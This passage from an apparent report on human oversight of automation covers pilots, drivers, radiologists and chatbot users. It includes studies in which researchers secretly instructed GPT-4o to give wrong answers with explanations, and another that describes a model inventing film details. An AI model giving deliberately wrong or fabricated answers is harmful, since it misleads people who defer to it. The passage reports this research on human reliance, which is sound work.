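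These measures follow one of Bainbridge's suggestions, that operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that isn't possible, practise in a simulator. She also pointed out that nobody can program a simulator with a fault that no one has anticipated, so crews have to practise general problem-solving as well as specific responses.

Airlines also try to protect monitoring with procedures. On a two-pilot flight deck, one pilot flies and the other is assigned to monitor the aircraft and the first pilot's actions. If one pilot looks away to deal with a radio call or a checklist, the other should still be watching. But Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias also affects teams, which suggests that a second person is not a complete remedy, since both may trust the same display.

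It is hard to show how much any of this has helped, because fatal airline accidents are so rare that a change in training could prevent some without clearly lowering the accident rate. In 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA lacked a sufficient process for assessing whether pilots could monitor automation and fly by hand.

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a simulated Boeing 747-400 with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising when an instrument had failed. A few minutes of flying by hand may therefore maintain the skill that fades least. The co-pilots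 of Flight 447 were able to move the controls but didn't work out what the aircraft was doing.

### Drivers who know the system

Many new cars can keep to their lane and hold a set distance from the car in front. The driver remains responsible and must watch the road the whole time, so engineers call this partial automation. The driver is much like a pilot on autopilot, but has no co-pilot or regular simulator training and, in most emergencies, has little time to react.

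The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent people Volvo S90s, equipped with a system called Pilot Assist, for four weeks and filmed them driving. In the first trial, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) looked for signs that drivers had stopped paying attention to the car, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

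After a month, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. Reagan said in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020) that they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. But only ten people in the trial drove with Pilot Assist.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) added two more groups and analysed all 29 drivers in the same way. Volvo dealers had updated the software between groups, so each group drove a slightly different system. The table shows how much of their time on highways and similar roads the drivers spent handling phones or the car's controls, eating, grooming or doing something else with their hands and eyes.

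| Drivers | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 (10) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| 2017–18 (10) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| 2018–19 (9) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

The first 20 drivers were wary for two weeks, doing fewer other things while the car was steering than while they were steering themselves. This reversed in the next two weeks, when they were distracted more than three times as often with Pilot Assist as before. The last nine were distracted about a third of the time throughout.

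The two groups were also distracted in different ways. The 2017–18 drivers used electronics less with Pilot Assist in the second half of the month, but the time they spent on things like eating and grooming rose from about 1% to 24%. They almost never took both hands off the wheel. The 2016–17 drivers did so 0.5% of the time in the first two weeks and 6.2% in the next two, so the "12 times" figure comes from a habit that the ten later drivers didn't develop.

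These results come from very little driving. In the second half of the month, the 2017–18 drivers used Pilot Assist for 0.6 hours in the analysed recordings, so their 24.7% represents about nine minutes. The 2016–17 group, whose overall increase was not statistically significant, contributed one hour. The 2016–17 drivers were also the ones in the 2021 trial, so only the 2017–18 data independently replicate the finding that attention fell with experience.

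The high level of distraction in the last group is better supported, since it is based on almost 26 hours of driving with Pilot Assist, but its cause is unclear. By then the system steered more continuously and gave more insistent warnings. The researchers had also recruited people who drove more on highways and had emphasised the system's benefits when training them. Any of these differences could have made the drivers more willing to look away.

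Drivers can even satisfy a system designed to keep them attentive without paying much attention. Another team from IIHS and MIT followed 14 people new to partial automation while they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's Autopilot system checked for small steering wheel movements and warned drivers if it detected none. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports 3,858 warnings in just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot, or about one every three miles.

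Between the first and fourth weeks, initial reminders per mile rose by 26%, while the number that escalated to stronger warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could wait before nudging the wheel. They also looked away and took their hands off the wheel more often around the time of a reminder than they had at first. About half of the reminders came when a driver already had a hand on the wheel, and in that sense were false alarms. The steering sensor has the same weakness as Bainbridge's log: it records an action that people can perform without looking at what they are supposed to be watching.

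Drivers do stay alert to failures they have learned to expect. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, interviewed 103 Tesla owners about when they turned the automation off. Most also had an early version of Full Self-Driving, which extended partial automation to city streets. They described taking over when they expected the car to make a mistake, for example in bad weather, at intersections or near roadworks. They were enthusiasts from online forums, 91% of them men, and were reporting their own behaviour. Still, such drivers may judge quite well when to rely on a system that often goes wrong in ways they can see. The Volvo drivers, by contrast, lost attention on fast, regular roads, where the system usually worked.

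None of these studies measured whether the drivers became more likely to crash. In *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, IIHS notes that field tests and insurance claims suggest safety benefits from adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance, but have not shown them for automatic lane centring. Reagan adds that in every investigation his team had seen of a fatal crash involving partial automation, investigators named driver disengagement as a major factor, though these cases can't be used to determine how often inattentive drivers arrive safely.

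### Driverless taxis and the people who fear them

Driverless taxis avoid the problem of inattentive drivers because passengers don't have to supervise the driving. They only decide whether to get in. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs these taxis in several American cities.

The most detailed safety figures come from Waymo. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at the company studied 56.7 million miles that its cars drove without anyone at the wheel up to January 2025. In a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), they compared the cars' crashes with an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed in the same cities, based largely on police reports. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

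The differences are probably too large to come only from the choice of comparison. But many minor crashes go unreported, so the researchers had to estimate how many were missing from the human figures, and outsiders would reasonably want to repeat the analysis. The study also covered too few miles to show much about deaths alone. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to cause less than one death over the distance studied.

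Public fear has not followed this safety record. AAA, the American motoring club, regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. In early 2017, 78% said yes, the same as a year before (Gajanan, 2017, *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds*). The figure fell to 63% later that year, but was back up to 73% by 2018 (Insurance Journal, 2018, *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles*) and still above 70% in 2019 (Automotive Fleet, 2019, *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles*).

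Fear of self-driving cars then fell and rose again. Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* reports that 55% were afraid in 2022, 68% in 2023 and 66% in 2024, and mentions several well-publicized incidents. In the 2025 survey, InsideEVs reported, 61% were afraid, 26% were unsure and 13% would trust such a car. Fear was about as common in 2025 as in late 2017, although companies had put driverless taxis on the streets in between.

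The survey's margin of error in 2025 was 4.4 points, according to Kelley Blue Book, so the small falls after 2023 may be due to chance. The 13-point jump between 2022 and 2023 is harder to attribute to chance. Pew's measure of concern about AI in general also rose sharply between those two years, so some of the new fear of driverless cars may have come from AI news unrelated to driving.

Other surveys find widespread unease. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* reports a more favourable survey by Cox Automotive, a company that serves car dealers, which found 55% of Americans open to using a driverless taxi. But 18% of Cox's respondents said they had used one, several times the share in other national surveys,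 so its sample may have been unusual or its question unclear.

### Does riding in one change people's minds?

In February 2026, 5% of American adults had ridden in a driverless car, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026). Of these, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, found a similar gap with a looser definition of comfort. In their survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026, 72% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be comfortable riding in one alone, compared with 21% of people who hadn't.

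A good ride in a driverless car may well reassure people, but people who are already comfortable with the cars are also more likely to ride in one. About 7% of the adults in Batur and Pendyala's survey had done so. Their figures imply that roughly one in five of the comfortable people had ridden, compared with about one in forty of the rest. The numbers would be the same if riding changed nobody's mind and nervous people mostly stayed away. The riders were also younger, richer and better educated than average, and each of these groups was more comfortable to begin with.

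The effect of living near driverless taxis is less clear. The taxis operate mostly in the West, where people were the most likely to have ridden in one, but Pew found that few adults in any region would feel comfortable doing so. Region is a crude measure of exposure, since someone in Montana may live hundreds of miles from the nearest driverless taxi. A survey of the same people before and after a service opened in their city would separate the effect of familiarity from differences between people who choose to ride and those who don't.

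Riding in a driverless car doesn't seem to change how much oversight people want. Three in four of Batur and Pendyala's respondents wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and the same share wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport. People who had ridden in a driverless car were just as likely to want these things as people who hadn't, although they were about three times as likely to trust AI-powered transport to be more reliable.

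Support for rules is broad too. In Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), 81% of respondents were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 78% wanted companies to be required to report crashes to the government. The group campaigns for stricter rules and commissioned the poll, so its choice of questions may have raised these figures. In the same poll, 61% said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns, so many of them seem to be worried more about a lack of oversight than about the technology itself.

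### Fear and inattention together

The public mostly fears cars that need no driver, while the drivers in the studies stopped watching cars that did need one. These findings concern different systems and mostly different people. But in AAA's 2017 survey, 78% were afraid to ride in a self-driving car and 59% wanted some autonomous technology in their next vehicle, so at least 37% must have said both. Some of those people could now be eating lunch while driving a partially automated car, and still be afraid of self-driving cars.

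Such a person may be consistent. In a driverless taxi she gives up control all at once, to a company she may know little about. In her own car she hands over the steering on a familiar road, sees it work, and can take it back at any time. She feels in charge, and can still feel that way long after she has stopped looking at the road. Nordhoff cites a study in which drivers spent more time on other activities as they got used to partial automation, yet reported focusing more on the road.

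For this reason, the manual control people want in driverless cars is a doubtful safeguard. A passenger who has been reading her messages would have to understand an emergency within seconds and handle it better than a system that normally drives more safely than she does. Crash reporting and independent testing give the public some control without relying on anyone in the car to pay attention.

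## Diagnostic AI in medicine

In experiments, radiologists have given good AI predictions too little weight and have also followed bad ones, though they should find it easier than drivers do to judge when to follow an AI system and when to overrule it. A radiologist who disagrees with the system can look at the scan again before signing the report, while a driver may have only seconds to correct a car.

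### Too little weight on good predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. An AI system trained on about 224,000 X-rays estimated the chance that each patient had a given abnormality. The radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information, some with the AI's estimates, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. They gave their own estimates and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

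Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared these answers with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with an abnormality and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the patient who had it 85% of the time. An ideal combination of the AI's estimate and a radiologist's would have done so 88% of the time.

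Seeing the AI's estimates did not significantly improve the radiologists' average accuracy, but seeing the clinical history did, reducing their average error by 4%.

The radiologists had not ignored the AI, since seeing its estimates reduced the gap between its answers and theirs by 18%. Few thought badly of it either. In a survey afterwards, 16% thought it was inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice. But they moved towards it much less than its accuracy justified. Agarwal and colleagues described this with an equation:

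*log(final odds) = b × log(AI's evidence) + d × log(initial odds)*

The AI's evidence is how many times more likely its estimate would be for a patient with the abnormality than for one without it. Someone who used all the information correctly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1. The researchers estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, which is odds of 0.25, and the AI gives an estimate that is eight times as likely when there is an abnormality as when there isn't. If the two opinions are independent, the radiologist should raise the odds to 2, or a 67% chance. With the weights above, the radiologist raises them only to about 0.5, or a 34% chance.

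Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's opinion too little weight and also treated it as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same X-ray. Giving the AI too little weight can't be the whole explanation, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough should still do better than without the AI.

When the AI gave a chance of disease between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their estimates where correct reasoning would have lowered them. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%, while the AI gives 30%. Only 10% of patients have the disease, so 30% looks like further evidence for it, and she raises her estimate. But she has already counted the shadow, and 30% may be low for an X-ray that shows one. If so, she should have lowered her estimate.

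The table groups their readings by what the AI's estimate seemed to show when treated as independent. Errors range from 0 to 1 and averaged about 0.22.

| AI's estimate, treated as independent | Share of readings | Change in error with AI | Change if used correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no stronger than it should seem | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, stronger than it should seem | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
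| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The large gain in a quarter of the readings and the smaller losses in the rest almost cancelled out. The AI improved radiologists' readings when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and worsened them when it was unsure. It also worsened readings when radiologists had been confident without it that the patient was healthy.

Individual results varied widely around these averages, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Daniel Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on AI recommendations, also found that people gave AI advice too little weight.

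Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists and AI should mostly work on separate cases. For one common type of abnormality, they calculated that even if missing it were extremely harmful, radiologists should handle only about half of the cases, and most of those without seeing the AI's estimate. The AI would decide the rest alone. This would reduce both mistakes and radiologists' time compared with having them read every case.

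The calculation depends on how these radiologists used this AI, a 2019 academic system that was given only the X-ray. They had looked at fifty examples of its output beforehand but had not been trained to combine its estimates with their own. If radiologists were better trained to do this, many more cases would be worth giving to a radiologist and the AI together. A more accurate system would also change the calculation, because giving it too little weight would sacrifice more accuracy.

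### Following wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested for the opposite error, too much deference to AI. They asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system, but the researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong.

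Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that wrong AI suggestions significantly reduced the share of mammograms that radiologists assessed correctly. This was true of inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists.

Another experiment recorded where radiologists looked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the share of cancers the typical radiologist caught fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was nothing to find. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so the AI seems to have affected both how thoroughly they searched and how they judged what they saw.

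These results don't prove that radiologists trust AI too much overall. Anyone who gives a system's advice any weight will sometimes follow its mistakes. Suppose the AI misses 100 of 1,000 cancers, and its false reassurance makes radiologists miss 32 that they would have caught. If its correct warnings help them find an additional 4% of the other 900, or 36, they find four more cancers overall. To judge whether radiologists rely on the system too much, researchers need to know how often it is wrong in ordinary use, which an experiment with planted errors can't measure.

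This also explains how both errors can occur in the same profession. A radiologist may move only a third of the way towards good advice and still be misled by bad advice. Telling radiologists to trust AI more would reduce the first error but make the second worse. They would do better with some way to tell which predictions to trust.

According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each answer, teaching users how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. The chest X-ray experiment gives some reason for doubt, because its participants saw probabilities and still misused them. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

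### Radiologists' habits after two years

An experiment lasting a few sessions can't show how people behave once they know a system well. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI to detect pulmonary embolism, the blockage of a lung artery, usually by a blood clot. The study covers more than 100,000 scans.

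At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the embolisms that the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected only 12%. When the AI found no embolism, they agreed 97% of the time.

The fall in rejections could mean that the radiologists had learned to use the AI well or that they had stopped checking it. Suppose 10% of the AI's alarms are false. If a radiologist rejects 30% of the alarms, at least two thirds of her rejections are wrong, and rejecting 12% would be much closer to the ideal. But if 25% of the alarms are false and she rejects only 12%, she accepts more than half of the false ones. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to reread a sample of the scans without knowing what the AI or the radiologist had concluded.

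Radiologists each read nearly twice as many scans per month as before, and patient mortality did not change. This is reassuring, but mortality is a crude measure, because most mistakes in reading scans aren't fatal and survival also depends on many other things.

Individual radiologists also differed widely, with some rejecting half of the AI's alarms and others accepting nearly all of them. Unless they saw very different patients, they can't all have relied on the system to the right degree. A hospital could look at these rates and ask the radiologists at either extreme to review some of their cases.

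### Colonoscopies without AI

Radiologists may be right to accept more of an AI system's findings and still get worse at working without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma was 8.1 percentage points higher with AI.

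Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared how well doctors at four Polish centres performed colonoscopies without AI in about the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off depending on the date. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

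Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%), compared with 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. That is 60 fewer patients per 1,000 (95% confidence interval 16 to 105). Fortune (2025) reported that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that overreliance on AI partly caused it.

The researchers compared patients examined before and after the centres introduced AI. This comparison wasn't randomised, because the trial randomly assigned patients to AI only after its introduction. The researchers also had no comparison group of similar doctors who worked through the same months without ever using AI. Anything else that changed over the winter could therefore have contributed to the fall.

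The mix of patients did change somewhat, with the median age falling from 62 to 59 and the share of men rising from 38% to 45%. Older people and men are more likely to have adenomas, so the first change would tend to lower the detection rate and the second would tend to raise it. After the researchers adjusted for both, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. But they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences, and they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination.

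It is also unclear how much harm the missed adenomas would have done. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before, at roughly 6 per 100 examinations. They found cancer in 6 patients before and 8 after. These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction.

Three months is a short time in which to lose a skill practised for decades. The doctors may instead have become used to waiting for a marker to appear and searched the screen less actively, which could be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. If so, their detection rate should recover after a period without AI, but the study did not test this.

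Experts disagreed about how to interpret the findings. A comment published with the study called it "the first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling, according to Healthcare in Europe (2025). Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a different study of AI in colonoscopy, by Okumura and colleagues, described "a reassuring signal" in its results. A trial that randomly assigned doctors, rather than patients, to work with or without AI for several months would show more clearly whether AI causes deskilling.

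A lasting decline would matter even in a clinic that always uses AI, because a doctor who finds fewer adenomas unaided will probably also catch fewer of those the AI misses.

### Replacing part of the second reading

Breast screening programmes often have two radiologists read every mammogram, so that each can catch what the other misses. This takes a lot of time from specialists who are in short supply. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could identify which mammograms still needed a second reading.

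The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or screening with AI. As Lund University explains, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The main question in the final analysis was whether AI would lead to more interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled round. The table combines the final results with earlier analyses.

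| Measure | Double reading | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening | – | 29% more |
| Radiologists' screen-reading workload | – | 44% less |

HealthDay (2026) reports the figures for interval cancers, and epocrates reports those for women correctly cleared. The figures for cancers found and workload come from ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Double reading caught 73.8% of cancers, and screening with AI caught significantly more.

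Some coverage claimed more than the data support, such as ecancer's report that AI reduced later breast cancer diagnoses by 12%. Each group had about 53,000 women, so the rates amount to roughly 93 interval cancers with double reading and 82 with AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI was not appreciably worse, and it did. The evidence that radiologists using AI found more cancers at screening is stronger, although some of those cancers might never have caused harm.

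If radiologists had read every mammogram once instead of twice, the number of readings would have fallen by 50%. The 44% reduction suggests that about one in eight mammograms still had two readings. This makes sense if the AI can identify the mammograms where a second reading is most useful. Suppose a second radiologist would find one more cancer in every 5,000 low-risk mammograms but one in every 100 high-risk ones. An hour of second readings would then find fifty times as many additional cancers in the high-risk group.

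The programme reduced human checking by deliberately delegating some of it to AI, but at least one radiologist still read each mammogram. The organisers chose in advance which mammograms would get less attention, kept a comparison group under the old procedure, and waited to see how many cancers each procedure had missed. If AI had done worse, they could have brought back the second radiologist. A tired radiologist who starts accepting every all-clear from the AI may save as much time, but nobody measures how many cancers he misses.

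The trial's results also reflect the effects of any overreliance. If the AI's marks made radiologists careless about the rest of the image, the cancers they missed would appear among the interval cancers. Radiologists using the AI did well despite any such mistakes. This is better evidence for a screening programme than a test of the AI alone, because radiologists and software can each be accurate separately but do badly together.

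The MASAI trial is a counterexample to the idea that radiologists and AI should rarely work on the same case, since its radiologists saw the AI's marks and the screening improved. However, the task was different from reading chest X-rays. The AI also determined how much reading to do as well as helping with it, so the trial can't show which role mattered more.

AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* described MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results. A programme with different software or less experienced radiologists would need to check its own interval cancers. It might also have radiologists read some mammograms without AI, since the trial did not test whether radiologists still read as well unaided as they had before using AI.

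Lead author Jessie Gommers said in the announcement of the full results, quoted by AJMC, that the results could justify using AI to reduce radiologists' workload and free them for other clinical tasks, which might shorten waiting times. Whether patients benefit in this way depends on what hospitals do with the time. A hospital could instead employ fewer radiologists, and would then have fewer people to call on if the software failed.

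### What patients want

Few Americans would prefer to rely on AI alone to read medical scans. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 American adults whether they would prefer to rely on AI alone, a person alone, or "a combination of both AI and a human" "if it were proven that an AI tool is more accurate than a human" at reading scans. Most (81%) chose the combination, while 14% chose only a human and 3% chose only AI.

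In the Quinnipiac poll, 95% of respondents wanted a human involved even when told to assume that the AI was more accurate than a human. Quinnipiac's Brian O'Neill took this as a sign of the lack of trust in AI found throughout the poll. But the question didn't say that the AI was more accurate than a human and AI working together. In the chest X-ray experiment, an ideal combination of doctor and AI would have beaten the AI alone. Respondents may have reasonably expected doctors to come close to this, although the doctors in the experiment did not.

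The question also didn't specify who would decide if the human and the AI disagreed. Patients would choose the combination whether they wanted a doctor to explain the AI's finding or to overrule it. Screening as in MASAI would fit either preference, since a radiologist and AI both look at every mammogram.

One reason patients want a human doctor is that they fear being treated as an average case. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge found that patients doubted AI would consider what was particular to them. A runner whose pulse has always been slow, for instance, might worry that a program would mistake it for a symptom. The meta-analyses of AI aversion found more broadly that people prefer humans for tasks that seem to call for personal treatment.

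For some systems this doubt is justified. The AI in the chest X-ray experiment had only the image, while the radiologists became more accurate when they also saw the patient's clinical history. A cloudy patch on the lung, for example, is more likely to be pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough. A system that also uses the patient's records could remove this disadvantage, though patients might not know that it uses them.

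Many people ask AI about their health anyway. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 20% said they had used AI tools for medical advice. The figure was 37% in households with incomes above $200,000 and 17% in those below $50,000. A Pew survey found that 22% of Americans had used chatbots for health information, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026).

Willingness to have AI involved in formal care seems to be falling. Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) reported that 42% of adults were open to it in January 2026, down from 52% in 2024. In the same survey, 51% said they had relied on AI for important health decisions without consulting a medical professional. This share is more than twice the 20% and 22% in the other surveys, which may have worded their questions differently.

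People may be warier of AI in a hospital than at home because someone else has decided to use it and the consequences seem more serious. At home they choose when to ask, can describe their own circumstances, and can ignore the answer. The most common uses in the Ohio State survey were understanding symptoms (62%) and explaining test results (44%), which may feel more like looking something up than letting AI make a decision. But a patient who decides from a chatbot's explanation that a result is harmless and doesn't call the doctor has made a medical decision that no professional has checked.

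## Chatbots as advisers

A doctor can use years of training to judge a suggestion from diagnostic software. But people often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, and the same chatbot will answer questions about blood tests, tax rules and films. Two teams of researchers have tested what people do when the answer is wrong. They planted mistakes or picked questions that the chatbot nearly always fails, so their results show how people handle a bad answer, but not how often they get one.

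### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a working paper from the University of Pennsylvania, reports three experiments with 1,372 participants. Shaw and Nave registered their predictions in advance. Participants solved seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. For example, if a notebook and a pencil cost $11 together, and the notebook costs $10 more than the pencil, how much does the pencil cost? Many people say $1, which would make the notebook $11 and the total $12, but the correct answer is 50 cents.

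In Study 1, a group of 121 people worked alone in a laboratory, and another 238 had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could consult or ignore on any problem. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on about half of the problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others, with a short explanation each time.

Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Both figures include problems on which they never opened the chat. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, scoring 77 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 65 for people working alone. Getting more wrong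 answers from the chatbot did not significantly lower their confidence.

The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves. A better measure is the drop in accuracy, which was 14.3 points across all the problems where the chatbot was set to be wrong. If the chatbot had no effect when people didn't open it, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the problems where they did. Roughly one wrong reply in four therefore misled a person who would otherwise have been right.

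On average, participants solved about 51% of the problems with this chatbot, compared with 46% alone, although it was wrong half the time. Their confidence rose by twice as much as their accuracy. If people consulted and followed a chatbot at the same rates, it would need to be right only about 36% of the time to improve their results.

In Shaw and Nave's Study 2, people with 30 seconds per problem consulted the chatbot about as often as people with no limit, although the researchers had expected time pressure to increase reliance on it. The time limit made everyone less accurate. Even so, when the chatbot was right, hurried participants who used it at least twice solved 71% of the problems, more than the 47% that people with unlimited time solved without it. When it was wrong, the hurried participants solved 12%.

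### Payment and feedback

For Study 3, Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people online. They paid one group 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a $20 lottery, and told them after each problem whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. It also followed slightly more of the chatbot's right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. The group had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since general suspicion would have made it reject more of both.

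| Problems solved in Study 3 | Without chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback also made people much better at solving problems unaided. Wrong answers from the chatbot lowered their scores by about 19 points from that higher baseline, while the unpaid group's scores fell by about 12 points from its own. These differences are imprecise because each participant had only one problem without the chatbot, but they don't suggest that payment and feedback reduced the damage from the chatbot's mistakes.

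The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback mattered more. Feedback may have mattered because it revealed that the chatbot made mistakes, which the unpaid group had no easy way to find out. But each participant had only six problems with the chatbot, about three of them with a wrong answer, and didn't consult it every time. Many of the wrong answers that people accepted were therefore probably the first they had seen, before any feedback had shown them that the chatbot could be wrong.

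### "Cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave call what they observed "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from "cognitive offloading", where a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the whole, as when using a calculator for one step of a longer problem. In this report's terms, surrender is a form of deference, and it becomes abdication when the person is still responsible for the decision.

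Across the three studies, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they accepted its answer 73% of the time. They rejected it and solved the problem 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong 7% of the time. People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept wrong answers. Those who did well on a short intelligence test or said they enjoyed effortful thinking were more likely to reject them, although in Study 2 by itself only trust clearly predicted who followed the chatbot.

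In Study 2, 170 of the 485 participants consulted the chatbot once or never, and they did about as well as people without one. These 170 trusted AI less and enjoyed thinking more than the other participants, but did no better on the intelligence test.

Shaw and Nave counted people as having surrendered whenever they accepted a wrong answer from the chatbot, which is a doubtful measure of whether they had stopped thinking. The 73% therefore includes some people who worked through the notebook problem, arrived at $1 themselves and then found that the chatbot agreed. The measure also misses people who copied a right answer without reading the explanation.

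Shaw and Nave also say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a better system can be the best choice. Their participants had reason to expect a modern chatbot to solve short puzzles, and the researchers hid how often it was wrong, which participants needed to know to decide whether to check its answers. Suppose someone in the paid group believed the chatbot was right 99% of the time. She could check an answer by solving the problem herself, which would catch about 64% of mistakes, since this group solved that share of problems unaided. With 20 cents at stake, each check would be worth 0.01 × 0.64 × 20 cents, or about an eighth of a cent. If she knew that the chatbot was wrong half the time, a check would be worth 6.4 cents.

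### Answering instead of admitting ignorance

A person who doubts a chatbot's answer can say she doesn't know, even if she has no better answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still do this when they can ask an AI. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. People seldom write about such details online, so a model trained on text tends to make them up. The researchers used Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time.

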